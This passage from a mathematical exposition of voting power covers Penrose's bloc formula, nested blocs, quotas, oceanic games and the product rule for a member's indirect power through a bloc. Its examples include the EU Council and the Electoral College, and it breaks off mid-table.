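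| $r$ | Power of the bloc | Bloc size among 100 others | Among 10,000 | Among 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 0.997 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |

To reach the last row, a bloc needs 23 per cent of the membership when there are 100 other voters, but only 0.3 per cent when there are a million, because the others' votes largely cancel out and the remaining margin grows only with the square root of their number. These figures describe the bloc as a whole and don't show what size gives its members the most influence.

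The formula still works when the other voters are blocs of unequal weight, if we replace $\sqrt{n}$ with the square root of the sum of their squared weights. *L S Penrose's limit theorem* (Lindner and Machover, 2003) gives the standard deviation of a random vote among such voters as half that square root. For Virginia among Luther Martin's thirteen delegations, the squares of the other twelve weights add up to 311, so $r = 10/\sqrt{311} = 0.57$ and the formula gives a power of 0.429. The exact value is 0.419.

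In this version, whether a bloc's power grows in proportion to its size depends on how large the bloc is compared with the typical margin among everyone else. When $r$ is small, $2\Phi(r) - 1$ is close to $r\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so doubling the bloc's size roughly doubles its power. Penrose stated this near-proportionality of power and weight for bodies in which every voter's weight is small. Once $r$ passes 2, the curve is almost flat because the bloc already decides nearly everything.

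### Blocs within blocs

A small group can control a bloc the same way the bloc controls the whole body. In one of Penrose's examples, fifteen people control 99 per cent of the decisions of 100 million random voters through nested blocs of 25, 69, 529 and 30,000. Starting with the fifteen people, each group's size is about three times the square root of the next group's size, so $r$ is at least 3 at every level.

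The groups have to vote in order, from smallest to largest. The fifteen agree on what they want and then meet with ten others. They are a majority of this group of 25, so they always win (thirteen would have been enough), and all 25 adopt the result. The 25 then vote as one in a meeting of 69, where the other 44 vote at random. All 69 adopt the majority decision and vote as one in a meeting of 529. The 529 then vote as one in a meeting of 30,000, and all 30,000 carry that meeting's decision into the general vote.

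The fifteen decide the final outcome only if the inner group is critical at every level. Different random voters determine this at each level, so these events are independent and we can multiply their probabilities. Ruff and Pukelsheim, in *A probabilistic synopsis of binary decision rules*, derive a product formula of this kind for voters' influence through blocs. In Penrose's example the product is 0.994, so his figure of 99 per cent is right.

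| Inner bloc | Group in which it votes | Random voters in the group | $r$ | Inner bloc's power in the group | Power of the fifteen if this group stops voting as one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 10 | (majority) | 1 | 0.95 |
| 25 | 69 | 44 | 3.77 | 0.9998 | 0.73 |
| 69 | 529 | 460 | 3.22 | 0.9987 | 0.31 |
| 529 | 30,000 | 29,471 | 3.08 | 0.9979 | 0.04 |
| 30,000 | 100 million | about 100 million | 3.00 | 0.9973 | |

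The last column shows how much the scheme depends on discipline. Each figure assumes that one group fails to act on its joint decision, so only the next smaller bloc votes together in the following round, while all the other groups vote as agreed. If the group of 25 breaks up, the fifteen lose little, because fifteen people voting together still have a lot of influence in a meeting of 69. If the 30,000 break up, only a bloc of 529 is left voting together among 100 million voters, and almost all the control disappears.

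Yet discipline is hardest to keep in the outermost group. On a typical question, about half of its 29,471 random voters, or some 14,700 people, will disagree with what the 30,000 decide but must still vote for it. Among the 25, at most ten people ever have to vote against their own preference. The scheme also assumes that nobody else organises. A rival bloc of 40,000 in the general vote would take most of the fifteen's power.

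### A two-thirds quota

A bloc far smaller than a third of a large body can control it under simple majority, but not when proposals need two thirds of the votes. Let the whole body have $N$ members and a quota of $2N/3$. The $N-b$ members outside the bloc cast about $(N-b)/2$ yes votes, so if the bloc votes yes as well, the expected total is

$$b + \frac{N-b}{2} = \frac{N+b}{2}.$$

If the bloc and half of the other members vote yes, the total reaches $2N/3$ only when $b$ reaches $N/3$. If the bloc is well below a third of the membership, proposals usually fail however it votes. If it is well above a third, its support is usually enough to pass a proposal, and it also has a veto.

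To find how sharp the change is, we can apply the normal approximation again. The bloc is critical if the others cast at least $2N/3 - b$ yes votes but fewer than $2N/3$. The upper limit is so far above the average that we can ignore it. Subtracting half a vote from the lower limit, as before, and dividing the distance from the mean by the standard deviation $\sqrt{N-b}/2$ gives

$$\text{power of the bloc} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{b - N/3 + 1}{\sqrt{N-b}}\right).$$

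| Bloc's share of members | 300 members, simple majority | 300 members, two thirds | 30,000 members, two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 30% | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| 33⅓% | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 35% | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The bloc's power rises over a range of about twenty percentage points with 300 members and about two points with 30,000. On the nine-member board the change is barely visible. If proposals need six votes, the bloc of three is critical when three, four or five of the other six members vote yes, which has probability 41/64, or 0.64.

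If the quota is a fraction $\kappa$ of the membership, a bloc has a veto once its share exceeds $1 - \kappa$, but its Banzhaf power, which assumes that the other members vote at random, becomes large only when its share nears $2\kappa - 1$. These thresholds happen to be equal at a two-thirds quota. At a three-quarters quota, the bloc needs more than a quarter of the membership for a veto and about half for large Banzhaf power. A bloc with 40 per cent of a large body then has a veto but almost no Banzhaf power, because under random voting the proposals it could block would have failed even with its support.

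That result shows a weakness of assuming random voting when the quota is high. If 300 members voted separately and at random, a proposal would win two thirds of the votes less than once in 100 million attempts. Real bodies with such rules pass proposals because their members seldom bring one to a vote without broad support. In those votes, a bloc with just over a third of the membership decides whether the proposal passes, and a smaller bloc may too. The low figures in the table therefore understate what a blocking minority can do.

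### Very large bodies

If a bloc keeps a fixed share $c$ of a growing body under simple majority, then $r = c\sqrt{N}/\sqrt{1-c}$ grows without limit, so the bloc's power approaches 1 however small its share. A bloc with one per cent of the members reaches $r = 3$ when the body has about 90,000 members. The sum of the other members' measures approaches zero, so the bloc's Banzhaf index also approaches 1. Its Shapley-Shubik index is far smaller.

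Game theorists call a body with a few large voters and a vast number of tiny ones an *oceanic game*. Pradeep Dubey and Lloyd Shapley worked out the Banzhaf case in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (1979). Let the large voters have shares $w_1, \dots, w_m$ of the total weight, let the small voters have a combined share $\alpha$, and let the quota be $q$. As the small voters grow in number and shrink in weight, they split almost exactly in half. The large voters' measures therefore approach those in the smaller game

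$$\left[q - \frac{\alpha}{2};\ w_1, \dots, w_m\right].$$

If two blocs have 30 and 10 per cent of the votes and the quota is 51 per cent, the small voters have the other 60 per cent and supply 30 of the 51 points. This leaves the game $[21; 30, 10]$, in which the larger bloc is a dictator and the smaller one is a dummy. Leech gives this example and several others with the same outcome, including blocs of 20 and 5 per cent. Adding a third bloc can change the result. With blocs of 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the reduced game is $[31; 30, 20, 10]$, in which the largest bloc needs one partner, and the indices are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

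The larger of two blocs has nearly all the power even when it is only slightly larger. In a body of 10,000 where one bloc has 1,000 members, another has 800, and the remaining 8,200 vote at random, the two blocs almost always win when they vote the same way. The smaller bloc could reverse that result by switching sides only if the other members opposed the larger bloc by an unlikely margin. When the blocs disagree, the larger one starts with a lead of 200 votes, while the margin among the other members has a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{8{,}200}$, or about 91.

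If the two blocs agree and the larger one then switches sides, it has the same lead of 200, so the switch would usually reverse the result. The larger bloc is therefore critical with probability about $\Phi(200/91)$, or 0.986, whether or not the blocs agree, and the smaller bloc is critical with probability 0.014. Without the smaller bloc, the bloc of 800 would have almost complete control.

By the same calculation, a rival bloc of 40,000 would reduce the power of Penrose's bloc of 30,000 to about 0.16, and a rival bloc of 60,000 would reduce it to about 0.001.

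Real bodies are finite, so Leech compared the limit with direct calculations for two British companies, treating shareholders as the voters. In Conder Group, the largest shareholder had 35 per cent of the votes and the second largest had 12.5 per cent. The direct calculation, with 78 shareholders, gave them Banzhaf indices of 92 and 0.3 per cent, while the limit gave 99 and 0.1 per cent. The limit was inaccurate for Aurora, where the largest shareholder had 2.9 per cent of the votes. It gave that shareholder 7.4 per cent of the power, while the direct calculation gave 3.0 per cent. No holding in Aurora was large compared with the typical voting margin among the other shareholders.

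The limit also has exceptional points, where some set of blocs exactly meets the reduced quota. Weber's *Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games* (1979) considers three large voters with weights of 40, 30 and 20, an ocean of small voters with a total weight of 10, and a quota of 55. The reduced quota is 50, which the voters with weights of 30 and 20 meet exactly. All three large voters' Banzhaf indices then approach zero. If the largest voter gives a little weight to the small voters, each large voter's index jumps to 1/3.

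The collapse comes from rescaling, although Weber took it as an argument against using the Banzhaf measure for weighted voting. At the exceptional point the large voters' measures are 5/8, 3/8 and 3/8, so they still have plenty of influence. Each small voter's measure is tiny, but the sum of these measures grows without limit as the number of small voters increases, and dividing by that sum drives the large voters' indices to zero. The same effect occurs with two equal blocs under simple majority. Each bloc has a measure of about 1/2, but the small voters decide the outcome when the blocs disagree, and their combined index approaches 1 in a large enough body.

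### Indifferent crowds and informed boards

All these results assume that the other members vote independently and at random. In the preface to his 1952 book, Penrose conceded that this assumption of indifference did not fit the facts as people usually understood them. He defended it by arguing that an elected representative's future decisions are hard to predict, which makes voting more random than it looks to the voter.

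Uzunova (2021), in *Penrose and the Indifferent Crowd*, argues that Penrose developed his measure to tackle acute social problems of the Cold War that went well beyond voting. On her reading, indifference describes crowds of uninformed people whose opinions are weak enough to be close to random. A small, determined group could steer such a crowd, and the formula would estimate how large that group must be.

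The assumption describes even mass electorates poorly. In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) tested it on American and European elections and rejected it. They found that the probability of a decisive vote falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$ rather than $1/\sqrt{n}$, so real margins tend to grow in proportion to the electorate. If the margin among 100 million voters had a standard deviation of two million votes, a bloc of 30,000 would be critical in about 1 per cent of decisions, compared with 99.7 per cent under Penrose's model.

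A board of informed members is even less like Uzunova's crowd, because its members have read the same papers and many proposals have a strong case on one side. If each of the six separate members has an 80 per cent chance of voting yes on such a proposal, the probability that two, three or four of them do so is 0.34. The bloc of three then decides the outcome less than half as often as it would under random voting. The bloc can also decide more often than under random voting. If the six belong to two camps of three that disagree on every question, it decides every vote. The bloc's measure of 0.78 still describes its position under the voting rule when we know nothing about the other members, but a forecast of how often it will decide must be based on how those members actually vote.

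## How much influence a member has through a bloc

When three members of the nine-member board always vote together and the other six vote separately, the bloc of three decides the outcome in 78 per cent of votes under random voting. Each of the three has less influence than the bloc, because they first vote among themselves and a member who loses that vote has to support the other side on the board. A member's influence therefore depends on how often the bloc can change the board's decision and how often the member can change the bloc's vote.

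### The two-stage game

A bloc's members use its *internal rule* to decide how the bloc will vote. Felsenthal and Machover treat this rule as a simple game whose voters are the bloc's members. On each proposal, the members first vote among themselves according to their own opinions. Then they all vote in the full body as the internal rule requires, whatever they personally prefer.

The two stages together make a single simple game among the original members. Take a bloc of $b$ members in an equal-vote body with quota $q$, where everyone else votes separately. Let $X$ be the supporters of a proposal inside the bloc and $Y$ its supporters outside. The proposal passes if either

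1. $|Y| \ge q$, so that the outsiders can pass it without the bloc, or
2. $X$ wins under the internal rule and $|Y| + b \ge q$.

When members vote as a bloc, the number of yes votes can differ from the number of people who support the proposal. Suppose a body of six needs four yes votes, and three of its members form a bloc that decides by majority. A proposal with two supporters inside the bloc and one outside passes, because the third member of the bloc has to vote for it too. If one bloc member and all three outsiders support a proposal, it fails even though four of the six want it, because the whole bloc votes no.

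A member's *indirect power* is the probability that the member decides the final outcome through the bloc's vote. This is the member's Banzhaf measure in the two-stage game.

### The product rule

Felsenthal and Machover prove that indirect power is the product of two simpler quantities:

$$\text{indirect power of } i = (\text{power of } i \text{ inside the bloc}) \times (\text{power of the bloc in the body}).$$

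The first factor is the member's Banzhaf measure under the internal rule. The second is the probability that the bloc is critical in the full body. The proof has three steps:

1. Member $i$ decides the final outcome exactly when $i$ decides the bloc's vote and the bloc's vote decides the outcome.
2. Whether $i$ decides the bloc's vote depends only on the opinions of the bloc's other members. Whether the bloc decides the outcome depends only on the people outside it.
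3. Nobody belongs to both groups, and under random voting all opinions are independent. The two events are therefore independent, and we can multiply their probabilities.

If the bloc of three on the board decides by majority, each member is critical inside it when the other two disagree, which has probability 1/2. Each member's indirect power is this probability times the bloc's power on the board, $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac{50}{64} = \tfrac{25}{64}$, or 0.391. Without blocs, each member's power is 0.273.

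Ruff and Pukelsheim extended the product rule to cases where the outsiders have also formed blocs, so that the body consists entirely of blocs, each of which may use any internal rule. The second factor is then the probability that the member's bloc is critical when every other bloc votes yes with the probability implied by its internal rule. If every bloc is equally likely to vote yes or no, this probability is the bloc's Banzhaf measure in the bloc game.

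Majority rule makes yes and no equally likely in a bloc with an odd number of members, and so does majority rule with a coin toss to break ties in an even-sized bloc. In a bloc of four that uses a coin toss, a member can make a difference when the other three split two to one, which has probability 6/8. Joining the two settles the bloc's vote, while joining the one creates a tie, which the coin toss decides against the two half of the time. The member's power inside the bloc is therefore half of 6/8, or 3/8.

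Each member of a bloc of five is critical when the other four split evenly, which happens in 6 of 16 cases, so each has the same internal power (3/8) as a member of a bloc of four. Leech and Leech (2004) point out in *Voting Power and Voting Blocs* that, under majority rule, a member of any even-sized bloc has as much internal power as a member of a bloc one larger. Internal power is 1/2 in blocs of two or three, 3/8 in blocs of four or five, and 5/16 in blocs of six or seven.

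The product rule also works through several levels. In Penrose's scheme of nested blocs, fifteen people control 99 per cent of the decisions of 100 million voters. If the fifteen decide by majority, each has a power of 0.209 within the group and so about 0.208 over the final outcome, which means each decides only about a fifth of the outcomes. That is still about 2,600 times the 0.00008 each would have in an ordinary vote among 100 million people.

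### The nine members of the board

With blocs of 4, 3 and 2 on the board, each bloc has a Banzhaf measure of 1/2. Each member of the bloc of four has an influence of $\tfrac38 \times \tfrac12 = 0.1875$, and each member of the other two blocs has $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = 0.25$. Members of the largest bloc have the least influence because more people share the same power.

| Division of the board | Indirect power of each member, in the same order |
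|---|---|
| No blocs | 0.273 |
| 4, 3, 2 | 0.1875, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 3, 3, 2, 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0 |
| 4, 4, 1 | 0.1875, 0.1875, 0.5 |
| 3, 2, 2, 2 | 0.375, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125 |
| 5, 4 | 0.375, 0 |
| 3, and six who vote separately | 0.391, 0.156 |

When the blocs have 3, 3, 2 and 1 members, all nine people have less influence than they had with no blocs, including the eight whose blocs have equal shares of the power. The same is true for blocs of 4, 3 and 2. The indices of the bloc game do not show this loss in either case.

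A member can also have a lot of influence by staying out of a bloc. In the division into 4, 4 and 1, the member who votes alone decides the outcome whenever the two blocs disagree, and doesn't have to win an internal vote first. This member has an influence of 0.5, more than two and a half times that of a member of either bloc.

The woman who belonged to three different groups on this board has an indirect power of 0.25 when members vote in blocs by nationality, 0 by party and 0.375 by sex. Only the division by sex gives her more than the 0.273 she would have if everyone voted separately. Under that division her bloc decides every outcome, but her own vote decides well under half of them.

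### Why opinions must be independent

The product rule holds whenever opinions inside the bloc are independent of those outside, even if not everyone votes at random. If a common cause such as a scandal or a recession affects both, the third step of the proof fails.

In Straffin's model behind the Shapley-Shubik index, for example, all members share one unknown probability $p$ of voting yes. Suppose the board consists of three blocs of three that each decide by majority. A member is critical inside a bloc with probability $2p(1-p)$, which averages 1/3 over all values of $p$. Each of the other two blocs votes yes with probability $g = 3p^2 - 2p^3$, so they disagree with probability $2g(1-g)$, which averages 9/35. The product of these averages is 0.086.

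The correct figure is 1/9, or 0.111, because the nine members are in the same position and their Shapley-Shubik indices must add up to 1. The product is too low because the two events tend to happen together. If a member's two colleagues disagree, $p$ is probably close to one half, which makes the other two blocs more likely to disagree too. *“One Man, One Vote” Part 1* (De Mouzon, Laurent and colleagues, 2020), a study of the Electoral College, gives the same reason for not multiplying a voter's power within a state by the state's power under the Shapley-Shubik model.

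### Forming a bloc by consent

People who form a bloc voluntarily want to be sure none of them loses power by it. (One voter who annexes the votes of others, as a shareholder can by buying shares, need not worry about this.) Felsenthal and Machover call a bloc *expedient* if some internal rule gives every member more indirect power than they had before.

Two voters can never form an expedient bloc. To see why, fix the votes of everyone else, and suppose that the result would be no if A and B both voted no and yes if both voted yes. In every such case, the probabilities that A and B are critical add up to 1:

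- If either of them can pass the proposal alone, A is critical when B votes no, and B is critical when A votes no. Each has probability 1/2.
- If the proposal needs both of them, each is critical when the other votes yes, which again has probability 1/2.
- If only A can pass it alone, A is always critical and B never is.

These are also exactly the cases in which a bloc of A and B would be critical, so the bloc's power is the sum of their separate powers. Inside the bloc, the members' powers add up to 1, whether they share control or one dictates. Their indirect powers therefore have the same total as before, and one member can gain only if the other loses. Two equal members who share control each keep the power they had before.

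A third member changes this. Let A, B and C each start with power $r$. By the result for pairs, a bloc of A and B has power $2r$. Let $s$ be the power that C has once A and B have formed this bloc. When C joins, the result for pairs applies again, and the bloc of three has power $2r + s$. With majority rule inside, each member has half of that:

$$\text{indirect power of each} = r + \frac{s}{2}.$$

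All three gain unless C is a dummy after the first two have joined. In a body of at least four members who otherwise vote separately, C is never a dummy at that point, so any three members can gain by forming a bloc, whatever the quota. On the nine-member board, $r$ is 35/128 and $s$ is 15/64, which again gives 25/64.

If other members have already formed a bloc, the gain can disappear. Suppose a body of five needs four yes votes and two members vote as a pair, so that the game is $[4; 2,1,1,1]$. Each of the other three has a power of 1/4. If two of them join, the third becomes a dummy, so $s = 0$. If all three form a bloc with majority rule, each still has a power of 1/4.

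Felsenthal and Machover's six-member example is the body described earlier, where four yes votes are needed to pass a proposal and three members form a bloc. Without the bloc, each member is critical when exactly three of the other five vote yes, which has probability 10/32, or 5/16. With the bloc, the game is $[4; 3,1,1,1]$, and the bloc is critical unless all three outsiders vote no, so its power is 7/8. If the bloc decides by majority rule, each of its members has power $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac78 = \tfrac{7}{16}$, up from 5/16, even though the bloc's power is less than the 15/16 that the three members' separate powers added up to.

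Comparing the bloc's power (7/8) with the sum of its members' separate powers (15/16) is a mistake, because that sum is not the probability of anything. The members' indirect powers add up to 21/16 rather than to the bloc's 7/8, because under majority rule two members can be critical in the same internal vote.

The bloc's internal rule can undo the gain. If the bloc votes yes only when all three members agree, each member is critical inside it with probability 1/4. Each member's indirect power is then $\tfrac14 \times \tfrac78 = \tfrac{7}{32}$, less than the 5/16 each had when they voted separately.

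A dispute about the Council of the European Union arose from this confusion. Jan-Erik Lane and Reinert Mæland had studied what would happen if Italy, Spain, Portugal and Greece formed a Mediterranean bloc in the Council when it had fifteen members. Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis objected that the four countries' Banzhaf indices added up to 0.322, while the bloc's index was only 0.247, and asked why governments would ever join a bloc that reduced their power. Felsenthal and Machover replied that this question can't be answered by comparing shares of power. Measured as influence, the bloc's power is 0.356. If the bloc votes yes only when at least three of its four members agree, each member has an influence of 0.133, compared with 0.113 for Italy, the most powerful of the four, when they vote separately.

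A bloc can also have more power than the sum of its members' separate powers and still leave at least one of them worse off. In the same Council, a bloc of Germany, the Netherlands and Luxembourg would have a power of 0.1975, slightly more than the sum of the three countries' separate powers, 0.1951. For none of them to lose, Germany would need more than half of the possible power inside the bloc, the Netherlands would need more than a quarter, and Luxembourg could not be a dummy. No internal rule for three voters achieves this, so Felsenthal and Machover conclude that the bloc cannot work.

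That conclusion depends on the bloc using the same rule for every proposal. For the Mediterranean bloc, they suggest that the members could alternate between two rules, and doing the same here would give all three members more power than they have separately. Suppose they decide a random quarter of proposals by majority, and the rest by a rule that requires Germany and at least one partner to agree. Germany's average power inside the bloc is then 0.6875, and each partner's is 0.3125. Multiplying by the bloc's own power, 0.1975, gives Germany 0.136 and each partner 0.062, compared with 0.113 for Germany, 0.059 for the Netherlands and 0.023 for Luxembourg when they vote separately.

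### The internal rule affects outsiders

In the six-member body, a member outside the bloc is critical only if the bloc votes yes and the other two outsiders vote no. An outsider's power is therefore a quarter of the probability that the bloc votes yes, which depends on how the bloc decides.

| Support the bloc needs to vote yes | Probability that it does | Power of each member | Power of each outsider |
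|---|---|---|---|
| Two of its three members | 1/2 | 7/16 | 1/8 |
| All three | 1/8 | 7/32 | 1/32 |
| Any one | 7/8 | 7/32 | 7/32 |

The bloc game is $[4; 3,1,1,1]$ in all three rows, which gives each outsider a Banzhaf power of 1/8. This figure is calculated as if the bloc were equally likely to vote yes or no, which is true only in the first row, so it is wrong in the other two. In the last row, a proposal passes when at least one of the three members and at least one of the three outsiders support it. The two groups have the same role in that rule, so all six people have the same power.

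On the nine-member board with blocs of 4, 3 and 2, the method of breaking ties matters for the same reason. If the even-sized blocs vote no after a tie instead of tossing a coin, the bloc of four votes yes with probability 5/16 and the bloc of two with probability 1/4. These two blocs then disagree with probability 26/64, so the power of each member of the bloc of three falls from 0.25 to 0.203. Everyone else's power stays the same. Their blocs are critical when the other two disagree, and one of those two is the bloc of three, which is still equally likely to vote yes or no.

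Ruff and Pukelsheim calculate what would have happened in the old Council of Ministers if Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had voted as a bloc, deciding among themselves either by majority or by unanimity.

| Country | Separate voting | Bloc deciding by majority | Bloc deciding by unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy | 20/64 | 24/64 | 18/64 |
| Belgium, Netherlands | 12/64 | 12/64 | 6/64 |
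| Luxembourg | 0 | 12/64 | 6/64 |

With majority rule inside the bloc, Luxembourg would have had as much power as Belgium without reducing its partners' power, and the three large countries would also have gained power. In *Further Reflections on the Expediency and Stability of Alliances*, Felsenthal and Machover (2006) suggest that an informal agreement to vote this way may explain why Luxembourg accepted a vote that could never affect the outcome. The idea is plausible because the three bloc members already had a customs union. But Felsenthal and Machover offer no direct evidence of an agreement, and they mention that the governments may not have noticed the anomaly.

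### Dividing a bloc's index by its headcount

In 1959, William Riker studied deputies who changed party in the French National Assembly in 1953 and 1954, to see whether they were moving to where they would have more power. He found no evidence that they were. He measured each deputy's power by dividing the party's Shapley-Shubik index by its number of deputies. Leech and Leech argue that his test was inconclusive, partly because of this measure.

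Dividing a bloc's index by its headcount can misstate each person's influence. For example, a body of seven with simple majority might have two blocs of three that decide by majority, and one independent member. Any two of these three players can win, so each has an index of 1/3 in the bloc game. Dividing by headcount gives each bloc member 1/9 and the independent member 1/3. But a person's index depends on orderings of all seven people. A bloc joins the yes side when its second member arrives, which tends to happen near the middle of the ordering. The independent member is equally likely to arrive at any point, and is pivotal only when exactly one bloc has already joined. This happens in 9/35 of the orderings, which gives the independent member an index of 0.257. The six bloc members share the rest equally, at 0.124 each.

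In the bloc game, all orderings of the blocs are equally likely. But when people arrive one by one, the large blocs are more often in the middle, where the outcome is decided. Grofman, Lindner and Owen describe the same effect in the Electoral College in *Modified Power Indices for Indirect Voting*. If each citizen arrives at a random time, the variance of the time at which a state acquires a majority is inversely proportional to its population. California had 66 times as many people as Alaska in 1970, so the standard deviation of Alaska's time was about eight times that of California's.

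Owen (1975), in *Evaluation of a Presidential Election Game*, worked out how to approximate the correct index for individual citizens. Leech and Leech compared his later figures for four states, based on the 1970 census, with the result of dividing by population. The indices in the last two columns are in billionths.

| State | Electoral votes | Population | State's index divided by population | Citizen's correct index |
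|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 45 | 19,953,134 | 4.43 | 7.85 |
| Florida | 17 | 6,789,433 | 4.64 | 4.73 |
| Alabama | 9 | 3,444,165 | 4.76 | 3.48 |
| Alaska | 3 | 302,173 | 17.91 | 3.93 |

The correct calculation makes a Californian twice as powerful as an Alaskan, whereas dividing each state's power by its headcount makes the Alaskan four times as powerful as the Californian.

Even the correct index assumes that Californians are no more like one another than like other Americans. Grofman and his co-authors compare this to a system in which every citizen receives a random two-letter symbol at birth, and everyone with the same symbol has their vote counted for whichever candidate most of them prefer. They write that nobody would propose such a system, and states differ from it because people who live near each other tend to have similar opinions.

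De Mouzon and colleagues use a model that Kenneth May introduced in 1949, in which each state has its own unknown probability $p$ of supporting a candidate, independent of the other states. Since opinions inside a state are independent of those outside, the product rule holds. A voter's power within a state of $n$ people is $1/n$ instead of roughly $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, so the voter's overall power is the state's Banzhaf measure divided by $n$. In this model, voters in small states have the advantage. Whether large blocs favour their members thus depends on how similar the members' opinions are, which the voting rule does not determine.

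### The members of Luther Martin's House

Luther Martin compared the power of whole state delegations, which was almost proportional to their seats. He would have had a much better case against the large states if he had compared individual members. As *Martin Voting Power Index* points out, each of Virginia's ten members would have had over two and a half times the power of Delaware's only member.

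The product rule gives the exact ratio of a Virginian's power to that of Delaware's member. If the Virginians decide by majority, each has a power of 126/512 inside the delegation. The delegation has a power of 0.419 in the House, so each Virginian has a power of 0.103 there. Delaware's member always decides Delaware's vote, but that vote has a power of only 0.039, so the ratio is 2.64.

| States | Seats of each | Power of the delegation | Power of each member inside it | Indirect power of each member |
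|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 10 | 0.419 | 0.246 | 0.103 |
| Massachusetts, Pennsylvania | 8 | 0.318 | 0.273 | 0.087 |
| Maryland, New York | 6 | 0.236 | 0.313 | 0.074 |
| Connecticut, North Carolina, South Carolina | 5 | 0.193 | 0.375 | 0.073 |
| New Jersey | 4 | 0.151 | 0.375 | 0.057 |
| Georgia, New Hampshire | 3 | 0.112 | 0.5 | 0.056 |
| Delaware, Rhode Island | 1 | 0.039 | 1 | 0.039 |

A delegation's power in the House grows roughly in proportion to its size, while a member's power within the delegation is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of that size. A member's indirect power therefore grows roughly with the square root of the delegation's size. If all 65 members had voted separately, each would have had a power of 0.099. Bloc voting by state would have raised the ten Virginians slightly above that figure and lowered the other 55 members, including the six from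 Martin's own Maryland, below it.

State delegations do vote as blocs in the House when no presidential candidate wins a majority in the Electoral College. The House then chooses the President, and each state has one vote whatever its size. Miller (2009), in *A Priori Voting Power and the U.S. Electoral College*, calculates that Delaware's single member would have a voting power of 0.112, while each of Michigan's fifteen members at the time would have had 0.024. Delaware's member has more power because the two delegations are equally powerful and Michigan's is shared among fifteen people. But a Michigan member still has about a fifth of the Delaware member's power, rather than the fifteenth that dividing the delegation's power by its headcount would suggest.

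## What blocs do to everyone's influence

When the members of a voting body can group as they like, any three who would otherwise vote separately can gain influence by forming a bloc. Part of their gain comes from the members they leave out, who then have a reason to form blocs of their own. If everyone reasons this way, the members as a whole may end up with less influence than they started with.

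### One bloc in a legislature of 100

Leech and Leech study a legislature of 100 members in which a proposal needs 51 votes. One group forms a bloc and decides its vote by majority, and everyone else votes separately. They find that a bloc member's influence is greatest, at 0.1883, when the bloc has 13 members. The table gives the influence of members and outsiders at several sizes.

| Size of the bloc | Power of the bloc | Each bloc member | Each outsider | Average over all 100 |
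|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bloc | | | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 3 | 0.238 | 0.119 | 0.077 | 0.078 |
| 13 | 0.835 | 0.188 | 0.033 | 0.053 |
| 21 | 0.982 | 0.173 | 0.006 | 0.041 |
| 51 | 1 | 0.112 | 0 | 0.057 |

A member who votes alone always controls one vote. In a bloc of three, they control three votes half of the time, or one and a half on average, and their influence rises by almost exactly that factor, from 0.080 to 0.119. In larger blocs, a member controls more votes on average, but eventually the bloc wins so often that extra votes hardly help. Beyond 13 members, newcomers mostly reduce the influence of existing members. Outsiders lose influence as the bloc grows, and have almost none once it has more than about 20 members.

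A second bloc can greatly reduce the influence of the first bloc's members. If ten members form the only bloc, each has an influence of 0.174. If 21 of the others then form a rival bloc, each of the ten has an influence of only 0.023, below the 0.080 they each had before any bloc formed. Leech and Leech calculate the best size for a bloc that faces a rival of fixed size.

| Size of the rival bloc | Best size for the other bloc | Influence of each of its members |
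|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 0.1883 |
| 10 | 21 | 0.1596 |
| 20 | 31 | 0.1359 |
| 30 | 41 | 0.1227 |
| 40 | 49 | 0.1142 |

The best answer to a rival is a bloc roughly ten members larger, and the reward shrinks as both grow.

When two large blocs are about the same size, unaligned members can have the most influence in the legislature. Suppose a legislature has two blocs of 40, which break internal ties by tossing a coin, and 20 unaligned members. Each bloc is critical half the time, and each of its members has an influence of 0.063. Each unaligned member has an influence of 0.088, which is more than anyone would have without blocs.

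With two blocs of 33, bloc members and unaligned members have almost equal influence, at 0.070 and 0.068. Each bloc again has a power of 1/2, so a bloc member's influence is half the chance that the rest of the bloc splits evenly. An unaligned member matters only when the blocs disagree, which happens half of the time, and the other unaligned members split about evenly. Bloc members and unaligned members have equal influence when each bloc and the unaligned group contain a third of the members.

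Leech and Leech find that 33 is the only size at which two equal blocs have no incentive to grow or shrink. But as soon as one bloc is larger, members gain by moving to it, and the smaller bloc declines. This analysis covers only whether people would like to move, not whether the larger bloc would accept them.

### The best size for a single bloc

Gelman found a general formula for the best size of a bloc when everyone else votes separately. Suppose the body has $n$ members and the bloc has $b$ of them.

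1. Inside the bloc, a member is critical with probability of about $\sqrt{2/(\pi b)}$.
2. By Penrose's approximation, the bloc's power is about $2\Phi(b/\sqrt{n-b}) - 1$. If $b$ is small compared with $n$, we can replace $\sqrt{n-b}$ with $\sqrt{n}$.
3. Multiplying the two and writing $R = b/\sqrt{n}$ gives

$$\text{influence of a bloc member} \approx n^{-1/4}\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi R}}\;\bigl(2\Phi(R) - 1\bigr).$$

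4. Only $R$ depends on the size of the bloc. Setting the derivative with respect to $R$ to zero gives $4R\,\varphi(R) = 2\Phi(R) - 1$, where $\varphi$ is the normal density. The solution is $R \approx 1.40$.

The best bloc therefore has about $1.4\sqrt{n}$ members. It decides about 84 per cent of outcomes, and each member has an influence of about $0.57\,n^{-1/4}$, compared with $0.80\,n^{-1/2}$ without blocs. For 100 members the formula gives 14, close to the exact 13. In a body of 10,000 the best bloc has about 140 members, each with seven times the influence they would have without blocs.

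### When everyone joins

Gelman illustrates what happens next with four arrangements of nine voters who need five votes to pass a proposal.

| Arrangement | Members of blocs | Others | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. No blocs | | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| B. One bloc of five | 0.375 | 0 | 0.208 |
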